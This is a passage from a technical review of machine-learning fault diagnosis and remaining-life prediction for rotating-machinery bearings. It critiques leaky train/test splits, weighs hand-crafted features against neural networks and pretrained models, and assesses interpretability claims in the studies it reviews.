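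The abstract says the feature methods did better on four of the seven tasks, but the results section names only three clear wins and three close second places. The fourth win may be the axis, where all the models failed. The conclusion goes further and calls the feature methods "consistently" first or a close second across all data sets. An earlier version, *Comparing AutoML and Deep Learning Methods for Condition Monitoring* (Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider, 2023), covered one more task, recognizing human activities from a smartphone's accelerometer. It found no clear winner, a more modest conclusion that fits the numbers better.

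The comparison also uses the best of 70 feature combinations. On the two hydraulic tasks, the best and worst combinations were about 60 percentage points apart, so choosing features over a network does not protect a model from a change in conditions unless someone finds the right combination. Goodarzi and colleagues describe no further test data for confirming that choice, though the networks also benefited from a search over settings.

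Goodarzi and colleagues' result on model size is more useful to an engineer. Among the top three feature models for each task and test, 44% used fewer than 20 features. The best model for the hydraulic valve used four statistical moments, taken from the part of the pressure curve where the valve switches. An engineer can check four such numbers in an afternoon. The researchers attribute the small number of features to the tasks, which have few classes (often just healthy and faulty) and few examples.

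### How a bearing gets into its own test

The groups for Case Western and Paderborn are operating conditions, so the scores measure accuracy under new conditions on bearings the model has already seen. At Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, researchers used electrical discharges to burn pits 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch in diameter into the inner race, outer race or balls of healthy bearings. They ran each bearing on a motor test rig at four motor loads, from 0 to 3 horsepower. If the 3-horsepower recordings are the test set, the same bearings are in the training data at the other three loads. Paderborn University in Germany recorded 32 bearings, 26 of them damaged, under four combinations of speed, load and torque. Leaving out one combination also puts the same bearings in both the training and test data.

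Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, set out to measure how much this matters. They distinguish several ways of dividing bearing data:

- A segment-wise split cuts one recording into pieces and puts some in training and others in test.
- A repetition-wise split separates repeated recordings of the same bearing under the same conditions.
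- A condition-wise split separates recordings of the same bearing at different loads or speeds.
- A bearing-wise split puts everything from a given bearing on one side only.

Every split except the bearing-wise one causes data leakage, because a bearing's exact geometry, its mounting and the shape of its particular pit affect the signal as well as the type of fault. If bearing 7 is the one with inner-race damage, a model can learn to recognise bearing 7 and will score well on test recordings from that bearing.

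An artificial example in the study makes the mechanism exact. Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample has three features that carry the fault, with an average of 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. It has another 48 features that carry identity. Each of these averages 8 for a single bearing and 0 for all others. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible rule for a new bearing averages the three fault features and compares the result with 0.75, halfway between the two averages. The noise in an average of three has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, so the threshold lies 1.30 standard deviations from either average, and the highest accuracy anyone can reach is

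$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt3}{2}\right)=\Phi(1.30)\approx 90.3\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Vieira and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which can use all 51 features at once, and a decision tree limited to three successive questions. On test samples from the training bearings, the logistic regression scored above 90.3%, which is impossible without using the bearing's identity. On samples from new bearings, the tree did better when the training set held at least four bearings. Testing on the training bearings therefore inflated the scores and made the wrong model look better. It favoured the model with more capacity to memorise, and a neural network has far more of that capacity than a logistic regression.

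Data leakage between training and test sets is the norm in this field. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested on a single data set. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%, and five reported 100%. An earlier review of work from 2008 to 2020 found that 40 of 41 studies using the Case Western data had designs open to the same leakage.

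### One trained model, several test sets

In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% under stricter splits. This drop has two possible causes, because a bearing-wise split removes the leakage but also leaves fewer bearings to train on, which should lower accuracy by itself. Vieira and colleagues separated the two effects by training a network once and changing only the test set.

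For Paderborn, the training data covered three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repetitions under each, and the first 75% of each recording. This left four kinds of data for testing the same trained network: bearings not used in training, training bearings under the fourth condition, training bearings in the remaining repetitions, and the last quarter of the training recordings. The experiment was repeated for 20 different divisions of the bearings into training and test sets.

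The score is the macro AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a signal with a given fault above one without it, averaged over fault types. Random guessing gives 50%. The network received either the raw samples, their spectrum or their envelope spectrum.

| Source of the test signals | Paderborn, raw | Paderborn, spectrum | Paderborn, envelope spectrum | Case Western, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
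| New bearings | 54% | 61% | 77% | 63% |
| Known bearings, new condition | 87% | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Known bearings, new repetition | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Later part of a training recording | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the raw Paderborn signal, the same network scores 54% or 99% depending on which signals are in the test set. The network did not change, so a lack of training bearings cannot explain the difference.

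In the more extreme Case Western version, each network learned from just three recordings, one for each type of fault, all at the same load. It scored 100% on the same three bearings at other loads but 63% on bearings with pits of another size. Vieira and colleagues examined the 15 learned features with the largest weights for each fault in a network trained this way. Recordings of one bearing at different loads gave similar values for these features. For inner-race and outer-race damage, other bearings with the same fault gave inconsistent values, so the network had mostly learned features specific to the bearings it was trained on.

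Leakage would therefore produce the near-perfect scores that some of Goodarzi and colleagues' models got on Case Western with a load left out, whatever features the models used. Their Paderborn result has the same weakness. Their benchmark gives some evidence about known machines under changed conditions, where feature methods and networks scored similarly. It gives little evidence about new machines, apart from the type of test that every method failed.

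Leakage can also hide the value of signal processing. On new Paderborn bearings, the envelope spectrum beat the raw signal by 23 points. When the test set held other repetitions or segments from the training bearings, the gap shrank to about one point. When it held a new operating condition, the plain spectrum beat the envelope spectrum, so a researcher who chose an input from that test would have chosen the wrong one for new bearings.

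The effect was smaller on the third data set, from the University of Ottawa. Testing on known bearings at a more severe stage of damage raised the score on raw signals only from 87% to 90%. But these signals made up at most a third of the test set, and every Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and damaged, so identifying the bearing is not enough to tell whether it is faulty. Testing on later parts of the training recordings again gave nearly 100%.

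### Features and networks on new bearings

For the main comparison, Vieira and colleagues tuned each model and then trained and tested it on 100 different bearing-wise splits. They used four data sets:

- Ottawa has 20 bearings, five for each of four faults (inner race, outer race, ball and cage), and each one appears healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged.
- From Paderborn, they took the 17 bearings that were healthy or had a single fault from natural wear in accelerated life tests.
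- From Case Western, they took 18 faulty bearings and the two healthy ones.
- The HUST set, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, has 33 bearings, of which five are healthy, 14 have one artificial fault and 14 have two at once.

The hand-crafted features, at most 25 numbers per signal, were RMS, peak-to-peak height, kurtosis, skewness, crest factor, and the heights of the first five multiples of each fault frequency in the envelope spectrum. They went into a random forest, which averages the votes of 200 decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between the classes. The network, WDCNN, is convolutional, with a wide first filter and about 172,000 weights. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over the 100 splits.

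| Model and input | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western | HUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw signal | 90.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 19.5 | 63.2 ± 10.2 | 76.9 ± 5.3 |
| Network, spectrum | 93.1 ± 4.3 | 63.9 ± 16.1 | 70.9 ± 9.0 | 69.4 ± 6.7 |
| Network, envelope spectrum | 89.9 ± 6.1 | 79.6 ± 13.1 | 74.5 ± 9.4 | 74.3 ± 4.6 |
| Random forest, hand-crafted features | 85.6 ± 4.7 | 69.8 ± 15.7 | 85.1 ± 8.9 | 80.5 ± 5.5 |
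| SVM, hand-crafted features | 81.3 ± 8.6 | 64.4 ± 15.8 | 81.1 ± 6.8 | 74.6 ± 6.0 |

The forest scored 10.6 points higher than the best network on Case Western and 3.6 points higher on HUST. The best network scored 7.5 points higher than the forest on Ottawa and 9.8 points higher on Paderborn. So using interpretable features did not consistently lower accuracy.

Signal processing partly explains the network's win on Paderborn. The network learned its features from the envelope spectrum, which is computed with a formula that engineers devised for bearings. On the raw signal, the same architecture scored 55.1%, about 15 points below the forest and barely better than guessing. Features learned from the raw signal beat the forest only on Ottawa.

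The set-up also favoured the network on the Ottawa data. Vieira and colleagues compared five network architectures on that set, chose WDCNN because it did best, and settled the details of its data augmentation there too. They kept both choices for the other three sets, retuning only the batch size, learning rate and input scaling. An architecture chosen on Paderborn might have done better on Paderborn. The network results on those three sets are therefore a lower bound on what deep learning could achieve, and a better network could close the forest's small lead on HUST.

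Vieira and colleagues suggest that networks need a greater variety of bearings than Case Western offers. Their tests partly support this. On Ottawa they varied the number of training bearings per fault from one to four, while keeping the total number of training samples constant, and the score rose with each extra bearing. The trend was the same on the other sets, but on Case Western and HUST they tested it with the forest, so variety helps hand-crafted features too. Variety also can't fully explain whether networks or hand-crafted features score higher, because a network scored highest on Paderborn, which has the fewest damaged bearings in training (seven, against twelve for Case Western).

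The kind of damage may matter as well. The forest did better on the two sets with artificial faults, Case Western and HUST, and worse on Paderborn, where the faults came from wear. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnostics* (Najah, 2026), a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, compared sample recordings of both kinds of damage from Paderborn. Artificial pits gave a kurtosis of about 11.6 on the outer race and 11.8 on the inner race. Natural damage gave 2.6 and 2.2, at or below the value for a healthy bearing. In the envelope spectrum, the peak at the outer-race frequency was nearly three times as high for the artificial pit as for natural damage. This agrees with Howard's warning that cut defects have sharper edges than real ones. The difference would explain why features designed to detect sharp impacts do well on artificial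 faults, though four data sets are too few to test the idea.

Najah's thesis also shows that hand-crafted features don't protect a model from leakage. Najah computed 178 of them from vibration and motor current on all 32 Paderborn bearings and gave them to ordinary classifiers. Performance was measured by macro F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, where 1 is best. When each recording was kept entirely in the training or test data, but recordings from the same bearing could appear in both, macro F1 reached 0.998. When the test bearing was absent from training, the same classifier fell to 0.57. The failures were concentrated on particular bearings, including a healthy one that the classifier almost never recognised as healthy, and did not follow the severity of the damage.

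### How far the spreads limit the conclusions

The standard deviations in the comparison are large, mostly because the score depends on which bearings happen to be in the test set. The 100 splits are not independent experiments, since each one reshuffles the same 17 to 33 bearings, and more splits would not add new ones. Dividing the standard deviation by ten, as one would for 100 independent experiments, would therefore understate the uncertainty of the average and make every gap between the forest and the best network look far larger than that uncertainty.

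The spreads allow a rough estimate of how often each model would score higher on a split, assuming that the scores of the forest and the best network vary independently from split to split and follow a normal distribution. On Ottawa, the network's lead of 7.5 points is 1.2 times the standard deviation of the difference, $\sqrt{4.3^2+4.7^2}\approx6.4$, so the network would score higher on about 88% of splits. It would also score higher on about 68% of splits on Paderborn, while the forest would score higher on about 79% on Case Western and 68% on HUST. If the same bearings are hard for both models, their scores move together and these percentages would be higher. Vieira and colleagues report no direct test of the forest against the network.

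The Ottawa and Case Western rankings are therefore probably real for those bearings and those models. The other two rankings are weak preferences. None of the four is much use for predicting the ranking on a fifth set of bearings, since the rankings differ between sets.

The Paderborn scores may also be too low. The university's original paper on the data reported 98.3% accuracy with a split that Vieira and colleagues describe as apparently bearing-wise, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but could not reproduce these results, and they don't say where the difference comes from.

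Even the best-scoring models raise many false alarms when the threshold is set to catch 90% of faults. The Ottawa network raises a false alarm for 6.5% of signals without inner-race damage, which might be tolerable, and for 46% of signals without cage damage. The Paderborn network raises one for 24% of signals without inner-race damage and 60% of those without outer-race damage. The Case Western forest raises one for 27% to 42% of signals, depending on the fault. Apart from the 6.5%, these rates are too high for a plant with hundreds of mostly healthy bearings. The literature's scores of 99% come from leaky tests, so a plant manager who relied on them would discover the false alarms only after installation.

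### Shaft speed and bearing geometry

Hand-crafted features can be harder to compute in a factory than on the public data sets, and the accuracy tables don't show this. For example, to measure the height of the envelope spectrum at a fault frequency, one must first calculate that frequency from the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry. The public data sets supply both. In a factory, the speed may vary or go unrecorded, and nobody may know which bearing is installed.

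The IMS bearing shows how precise the shaft speed and bearing data have to be. Its outer-race frequency at 2,000 revolutions per minute is 236.4 Hz, so the fifth multiple lies at 1,182 Hz. A 1% error in the speed moves that multiple by 12 Hz, while a one-second recording has a resolution of 1 Hz, so a program that reads the spectrum only at the computed frequency would miss the peak. If the program used 2,000 revolutions per minute when the shaft was turning at 2,512, the outer-race line would fall at the frequency computed for the inner race. A wrong data sheet has a similar effect, and there is disagreement over whether the IMS bearing has 16 or 17 rollers.

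Vieira and colleagues list the need to know the speed and the bearing's geometry as a notable limitation, and add that the approach needs a separate classifier for each type of fault, whereas one network handles all of them. A network on the raw signal needs neither speed nor geometry. Computing the whole envelope spectrum doesn't need them either, so a network that takes the spectrum as input may be a reasonable compromise when the records are poor. But that input doesn't identify which part each spectral line belongs to, and an engineer who wants to check the diagnosis still has to look up the bearing.

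### Pretrained models on new loads and machines

Much of the work in 2026 has used pretraining to try to make up for the shortage of recorded bearings. A time-series foundation model is a large network that first learns from many unrelated signals, typically by filling in hidden stretches of them. Users then apply it to their own task, either frozen (with its weights unchanged) or after some further training on their data. The learned features might carry over to machines that nobody has recorded, but published tests so far give little support for this when the model is frozen.

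Silva (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, tested the time-series foundation model MOMENT on the current of an electric motor with zero to four broken rotor bars. The task was to count the broken bars, and guessing would score 20%. No recording had windows in both the training and test sets. When the test included the training loads, nearly all methods classified every recording correctly. At loads between the training loads or just above them, a simple classifier on frozen MOMENT features got 59% right, against 82% for a small convolutional network trained from scratch. MOMENT adapted to the motor data and connected to a small language model matched the network's 82% but took about 500 times as long per window.

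At loads lighter than any in training, every method failed, with between 22% and 40% correct. A broken bar adds a line to the current's spectrum at a distance of $2sf$ below the mains frequency $f$, where the slip $s$ is the fraction by which the rotor lags behind the magnetic field. At a load of 4 newton-metres, the slip is 0.039, so the line is 4.7 Hz below the 60 Hz mains line, and it is about seven times as strong with four broken bars as with none. At 0.5 newton-metres, it is only 0.5 Hz below the mains line and 1.3 times as strong. A window of a few seconds can hardly separate lines that close, whether the features are hand-crafted or learned, which explains the failure. Silva plans a hand-crafted baseline that reads these lines directly but has not run it yet, so the study doesn't show whether the formula would have beaten the networks at the loads in between. All the recordings come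 from one motor.

Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, tested models on simulated aircraft engines that were kept out of training. The task was to flag the last 30 cycles before failure. Frozen MOMENT, a 138-megabyte pretrained model, reached an AUROC of 73%. A 14-kilobyte autoencoder fitted to healthy data from other engines reached 96%, and Isolation Forest, a classical method that scores how easily random cuts separate a reading from the rest, reached 95%. On recordings of factory pumps, frozen MOMENT scored 55% and a one-class SVM 69%. Wen and Chen did not adapt any of the pretrained models, and Silva's result suggests that adaptation could close much of the gap.

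Models pretrained on machine data have the same problem. Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026), in *FreqCondNorm*, report 99.2% accuracy on Case Western with a split by run that they call leakage-free. A run there is one bearing at one load, so the same bearing can be in both the training and test data. Vieira and colleagues' networks scored 100% on this kind of test after training on three recordings. When Raounak and colleagues left the Case Western data out of pretraining and used the frozen model, its accuracy on that data was 24.7%. It was 82.1% on MFPT, another set of bearings, and 9.9% on a gearbox.

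Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, found an equally sharp drop and a way to recover from it. Their model scored 99.4% on a mixture of ten bearing data sets but 20.3% on a machine from Xi'an Jiaotong University that was not in its training data. With five labelled samples per class from that machine, it reached 95.6%. This may not help a factory if the samples came from the same bearings as the test signals, because the model may only have learned to recognise those bearings. A factory would also need labelled examples of each fault on its own machine, which it usually gets by letting parts fail.

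The model of Zou and colleagues also combines learned and hand-crafted features. Its inputs include the raw vibration, RMS, kurtosis, crest factor, envelope spectra, the shaft speed, the bearing's dimensions and the fault frequencies computed from them. Although it had all the information that hand-crafted features need, it failed on the new machine until it had labelled examples.

Another approach removes the machine's identity from the learned features. Li, Sano and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, turned signals from conveyor-belt test machines into lists of 1,024 MOMENT features. They trained one random forest to tell normal from abnormal operation and another to tell which machine a signal came from. They kept the features that mattered most for the first task, as long as few of them also mattered for the second. An anomaly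 detector trained on normal signals from two machines then worked better on a third with the reduced list than with all 1,024 features or with the raw signals. The method separates fault from machine identity, as in Vieira and colleagues' work on simulated bearings, but uses features with no known physical meaning. The study held back only one machine for testing, so it is too early to tell whether the method would work on a fourth.

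## Predicting remaining bearing life with a network small enough to explain

In diagnosis, the tests with new bearings found no consistent loss of accuracy from interpretable features. In prognosis, Lee, Azarian and Pecht (2020) do report a loss, in *An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery*. They estimated remaining useful life (RUL) with a network small enough for a person to examine. It was less accurate than a larger network, which they attribute to a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Their comparison can't show this, because the two networks differed in much more than size. A second experiment in the paper, on how little it takes to make a small network unreadable, is more informative.

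### The PRONOSTIA bearings

Lee and colleagues used recordings from PRONOSTIA, a test rig at the FEMTO-ST Institute in Besançon, France. Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues built the rig and describe it in *PRONOSTIA*. It presses on a single ball bearing with at least the bearing's rated maximum force of 4,000 newtons. Bearings on it fail after one to seven hours, whereas the first IMS test took over a month. Two accelerometers, one horizontal and one vertical, each record a tenth of a second of vibration every ten seconds.

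The builders released the data for a competition at a 2012 conference on prognostics and health management (PHM), so many researchers call them the PHM 2012 data. Competitors received recordings of six bearings run to failure, two at each of three combinations of speed and load. They also received recordings of 11 other bearings that stopped before failure, and had to estimate how long each one had left. An estimate lost half the points if it was 5% longer or 20% shorter than the true remaining life.

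Six runs are few examples for such varied bearings. Some wear gradually, and others fail suddenly with no slow trend beforehand. Nectoux and colleagues don't know which part of each bearing failed, and write that the balls, rings and cage may all be damaged at once. They therefore warn that methods that look for fault frequencies "do not work" on these data.

### From 2,562 numbers to four

Lee and colleagues turn a recording into an estimate of remaining life in four steps:

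1. They compute the power spectrum for each direction. A recording of 0.1 seconds gives values 10 Hz apart, so there are 1,281 of them between 0 and 12,800 Hz.
2. Octave-band filtering averages neighbouring values and leaves 88 per direction.
3. An autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from a short code, compresses the 176 values into four features.
4. A small network calculates the remaining life from the four features.

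An octave is a doubling of frequency. Octave-band filtering divides each octave into $n$ bands, and the edges of the bands satisfy

$$\frac{f_{i+1}}{f_i}=2^{1/n}.$$

With $n=16$, each band's upper edge is 4.4% above its lower edge. A band near 3,000 Hz is about 130 Hz wide, and one near 12,000 Hz is about 530 Hz. Near 100 Hz a band would be only 4.4 Hz wide, too narrow to combine a fault line with its sidebands. Lee and colleagues therefore use fixed 32 Hz bands at low frequencies and switch to the 4.4% bands at about 720 Hz, where the two widths are equal.

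The 88 numbers are hand-crafted features, but they are much less specific than energy at a fault frequency, and computing them doesn't require the shaft speed or the bearing's dimensions. The reasoning behind them is still physical. The metal's natural frequencies, mostly above 3,000 Hz, shift a little with operating conditions, and a wide band captures them even after a shift. Lee and colleagues also suspected that the first layers of a deep network learn to do something similar, and that supplying the bands directly would therefore make those layers unnecessary.

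The network in step 4 needs target RUL values for training. A healthy bearing's vibration contains few clues about how long it will last, so Lee and colleagues held the RUL constant until an algorithm detected an abrupt shift in the four features, then counted down to the failure. They rescaled this countdown to run from 1 to 0. If they scaled each bearing by its own maximum, an output of 0.4 means that 40% of the time between the shift and the failure remains, and nobody knows how long that is until the bearing fails. They report errors in seconds but don't explain how they would convert the output to seconds for a bearing that is still running.

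### Reading the four features

Lee and colleagues interpreted the features in two ways. In the first, they fed the network the spectra of one bearing in time order and compared changes in the features with changes in the spectrum. During the first hour, features 1 and 4 followed the vibration in a middle range, about 2,800 to 6,900 Hz in the horizontal direction. After four hours they followed the vibration above 8,192 Hz. Feature 1 also rose steadily towards the failure, as did the vibration below 2,048 Hz. This method can't separate features that change at the same time, and most things change together as a bearing wears out.

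The second method uses the decoder alone. Lee and colleagues raised one feature at a time from −1 to 3, held the other three at 0, and looked at the decoder's output spectrum. Raising either feature 1 or feature 4 strengthened the middle range, but above 6,888 Hz feature 1 strengthened the vibration and feature 4 weakened it. The first method had not shown this difference. The decoder is only an approximate inverse of the encoder and can produce misleading spectra if it has overfitted its training data. They therefore recommend using the two methods together.

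To find out how the last network uses the features, they multiplied the weights along each path from a feature to the output and added up the products:

$$I_i=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output. If a feature feeds two units with weights 2 and −1, and their output weights are −0.5 and 1, its importance is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 1 = −2, so the estimated life falls as the feature rises. With more layers, the same calculation runs backwards from the output one layer at a time. It ignores the nonlinear functions between layers, so it becomes less reliable as a network gets deeper. Feature 1 had the largest importance, with a negative sign, and feature 3 had the smallest.

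Finally, Lee and colleagues compared the peaks in the decoded spectra with the bearing's characteristic fault frequencies.

| Feature | Matching frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Outer race; 2 × inner race; 2 × and 3 × ball spin |
| 2 | 2 × outer race |
| 3 | Outer race |
| 4 | 2 × cage; 2 × inner race; 2 × ball spin |

These matches are weak evidence that the network uses bearing physics. No feature corresponds to a single part, and Lee and colleagues attribute one peak to either the inner race or the balls. The bands are also too wide to identify a fault frequency. At 1,800 revolutions per minute the shaft turns at 30 Hz and the cage at a little under half that rate, so the lowest band, 0 to 32 Hz, contains the cage frequency, its double and the shaft rate. Four fault frequencies with three multiples each could fall in up to half of the roughly 22 bands below 720 Hz, so a peak in a random band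 would have a good chance of matching one of them. Lee and colleagues don't compare their matches with the number expected by chance.

The autoencoder also learned from bearings at three speeds. Fault frequencies are proportional to shaft speed, so they are all a sixth lower at 1,500 revolutions per minute than at 1,800. Any line above 192 Hz therefore moves by more than 32 Hz, into a different band, and a feature tied to fixed bands can't represent outer-race damage at both speeds. Nobody can check the matches against an inspection either, because the builders of the rig don't know which parts failed. Such a check was possible for the cage frequency that Wide Learning selected. Interpretations based on broad frequency ranges are more believable, particularly the rise below 2,048 Hz as failure approaches, but they are less useful to an engineer.

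### Errors on two test bearings

Lee and colleagues compared four models by root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the error in the estimated remaining life. They report it for two test bearings, 1-3 and 1-6, both run at 1,800 revolutions per minute under a load of 4,000 newtons.

| Model | Bearing 1-3 | Bearing 1-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained network | 1,821 s | 4,742 s |
| Linear regression on the same four features | 2,094 s | 4,334 s |
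| Support vector regression on statistical features | 103 s | 7,276 s |
| Convolutional network | 43 s | 720 s |

The convolutional network's error is about 42 times smaller on the first bearing and about 7 times smaller on the second. If the models differed only in interpretability, that would be a great deal of accuracy to give up for an interpretable model.

But Lee and colleagues did not train the convolutional network or the support vector model. They took both sets of figures from *Remaining useful life prediction based on a double-convolutional neural network architecture* (Yang, Liu and Zio, 2019), which describes two convolutional networks that work in sequence on the raw vibration. The first finds the point where damage begins, and the second predicts remaining life from there. According to Lee and colleagues, the life prediction used two models for two patterns of wear, each trained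 on a single bearing run at the same speed and load as the test bearings. The predictions were then smoothed. The explained network was trained on bearings from all three combinations of speed and load, and its output was not smoothed. Lee and colleagues say that the convolutional network was closely fitted to the wear patterns in the test data and might do worse if trained on all the conditions.

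The two papers also used different methods to decide when damage begins. If the methods give different starting points, the errors are measured over different stretches of the bearing's life, and errors tend to be smaller over a shorter stretch.

To give the autoencoder enough examples, Lee and colleagues trained it on spectra from the test bearings as well as the training bearings. This leakage was mild because they did not give the autoencoder the remaining lives, but the features it learned fitted the test bearings better than they would fit a new bearing. The explained network therefore had an advantage, yet it still performed worse than the convolutional model.

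Lee and colleagues also conclude that their model is more accurate than support vector regression on conventional statistical features, but this is true for only one of the two bearings. On bearing 1-3 the support vector model's error was almost 18 times smaller than the network's. On bearing 1-6 the explained network did better, but the support vector model was a weak baseline there. Its RMSE was practically the same as that of always guessing three and a half hours over a seven-hour life, the longest in the data, which gives $25{,}200/\sqrt{12}\approx 7{,}275$ seconds. On the paper's second measure, relative accuracy, the support vector model did better on both bearings.

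Linear regression is the most useful comparison in the table because it used the same features and data as the explained network. It was 15% worse on one test bearing, 9% better on the other, and slightly better on both training bearings. Replacing the last network with this four-coefficient formula would therefore have reduced accuracy little or not at all, and an engineer could have read the effect of each feature directly from its coefficient, without the approximate importance calculation.

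### Adding convolutional layers

To test whether octave-band filtering replaces the early layers of a deeper network, Lee and colleagues trained two more autoencoders on unfiltered spectra. The first, which had the same layers as the original, underfitted, and one of its four features learned nothing meaningful. The second had extra convolutional layers at the beginning and end, and its features behaved much like the original ones. For example, feature 1 again responded to horizontal vibration around 4,096 and 8,192 Hz. This supports the idea that the early layers learn something like a set of frequency bands.

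But the methods for interpreting the network did not work on the deeper autoencoder. All four of its features changed constantly throughout the bearing's life, and the spectrum depended on their combination, so changing one feature at a time no longer showed what that feature meant. This is unsurprising, because training an autoencoder does not favour features with separate meanings, and extra layers allow more complicated mixtures. Lee and colleagues concluded that their methods may not apply to networks with too many layers, and that a network must be shallow for a person to understand it.

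The evidence is a visual comparison of plots from single trained networks. The original network's features may not be stable either. Lee and colleagues trained it five times and averaged the errors because each run produced different weights. An engineer who approved the four features of one version might therefore have to repeat the review after retraining.

Lee and colleagues came close to measuring the trade-off. The deeper autoencoder learned from the same recordings as the original, and its features could have gone into the same small network to estimate remaining life. Any difference in error would then have come from the filtering and the extra layers. But they report no life estimates for either of the additional autoencoders, only plots of the features.

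### Later models of remaining life

More recent work uses "interpretable" in several senses. In *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) set the demanding standard that people should be able to explain a model's predictions and relate its parameters to something physical. They are sceptical of the two most popular tools for explaining a finished model. LIME makes small changes to one input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, but it can give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by considering many combinations of them, but it can give credit to irrelevant ones. The two tools can also rank the same features differently, which leaves a maintenance team without a clear cause.

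The model in *CARLE* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) takes seven hand-crafted features per accelerometer, including energy, kurtosis and dominant frequency, and passes them through a convolutional network, an LSTM and a random forest. Razzaq and Zhao call it explainable because LIME and SHAP can score the features after training. The standard deviation scored highest, followed by the dominant frequency, which they link to cracks in the races. However, they search for the dominant frequency only between a third of the operating frequency and three times that frequency. On the IMS bearing, the race frequencies are about seven and nine times the shaft rate, so a feature with those limits would miss both. Razzaq and Zhao don't check whether the limits suit the bearings they tested.

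Their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable inputs either, because the three rival networks received the same seven features. They trained on one combination of speed and load in each of two data sets, and report errors for all 17 PRONOSTIA bearings and all 15 in XJTU-SY, a set of run-to-failure recordings from Xi'an Jiaotong University, including bearings from the training condition. On XJTU-SY, CARLE's average error was 5.7% of a bearing's life under the training condition, and 11.3% and 19.2% under the other two. Always predicting that half the bearing's life remains would give an average error of 25%. The PRONOSTIA comparison contains a mistake. On 15 of the 17 bearings, the mean squared and mean absolute errors listed for the three rivals are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for three cut-down versions of CARLE.

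In *A physics-enhanced bidirectional multi-order graph fusion network* (September 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Beihang University built parts of their model from Kolmogorov–Arnold layers. Each connection in these layers applies a learned curve, which can be plotted, instead of a single weight. The input to each curve is still an unnamed learned feature, and the study doesn't relate any curve to a fault frequency or a damaged part. Zhang and colleagues interpret smooth curves as a sign of regular wear and jagged ones as a sign of an unstable bearing. But on XJTU-SY they tested each bearing with a network trained on the other four from the same condition, so the jagged curves they present for one difficult bearing were presumably learned from the other four.

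Their network had the lowest errors in the comparison. Its average RMSE, as a fraction of a bearing's life, was 0.095 on the 11 PRONOSTIA test bearings, where the best rival had 0.125, and 0.069 on the 15 XJTU-SY bearings, where the best rival had 0.096. They did not try ordinary layers in place of the Kolmogorov–Arnold ones, so it is unknown how the interpretable part affects accuracy.

The test also doesn't measure prediction, because the model receives a bearing's whole run at once, up to the failure, while a maintenance team has only the recordings made so far. One of the model's branches passes information from later recordings to earlier ones. The correct answer for recording $t$ out of $T$ is $(T-t)/(T-1)$, so a program that only counted the recordings would have zero error. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the model with the forward and backward branches, the error more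 than doubled on both data sets. That would happen if the model depended on later recordings, but the removed part also has other functions.

Salinas-Camus and colleagues compared interpretable and opaque models more directly, but on simulated aircraft engines rather than bearings. They gave three models the readings of the same single sensor, trained them on 64 engines and tested them on 16. The opaque model was an LSTM. The second was a hidden semi-Markov model, which divides an engine's life into a series of states and adjusts the expected time in each. The third was a particle filter, which keeps many possible curves for the sensor's future readings and gives more weight to those that fit the readings so far. The LSTM was the least accurate, with an RMSE of 38 cycles, compared with 34 for the semi-Markov model and 24 for the particle filter. Using a single sensor probably put the LSTM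 at a disadvantage, since, as they note, deep networks usually do better with many inputs. The particle filter is also only partly interpretable by their definition. An engineer can compare its curves with the readings, but the curves are fourth-degree polynomials whose coefficients have no physical meaning.

The ranking of the same models changed on a test set of engines that included a type of fault absent from the training data. The semi-Markov model's error rose to 82 cycles, the LSTM's to 94 and the particle filter's to 110.

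## What an SKF team found a diagnostic network had learned

Lee and colleagues matched peaks in their network's spectra to fault frequencies, but a match doesn't establish that the network uses those frequencies. A more direct test is to remove a property from the signals and see whether the network still works. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021), Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues at the bearing manufacturer SKF did this with two diagnostic networks. They concluded that the networks had learned properties of the test rig instead of signs of bearing damage. Their experiments show that the networks relied on how the vibration's energy is spread over frequency, but it is less certain that this spread comes from the rig.

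### The networks and their inputs

The main recordings came from the drive end of the Case Western motor rig, at 12,000 samples per second. Liefstingh and colleagues sorted them into 12 classes by the location and size of the pit: four sizes on the balls, four on the inner race, three on the outer race, and a healthy class. They turned each half-second of signal into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as brightness. Following common practice, they computed each column with a Fourier transform over 256 samples (21 milliseconds), overlapped neighbouring windows by half, and resized the image to 112 by 112 pixels.

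Network A is a simple convolutional network with 69,644 weights. Network B follows a state-of-the-art design and has 6,463,180. On a fixed test set, A classified 94.8% of the spectrograms correctly and B 96.9%, though the data leakage in Case Western tests inflates such scores.

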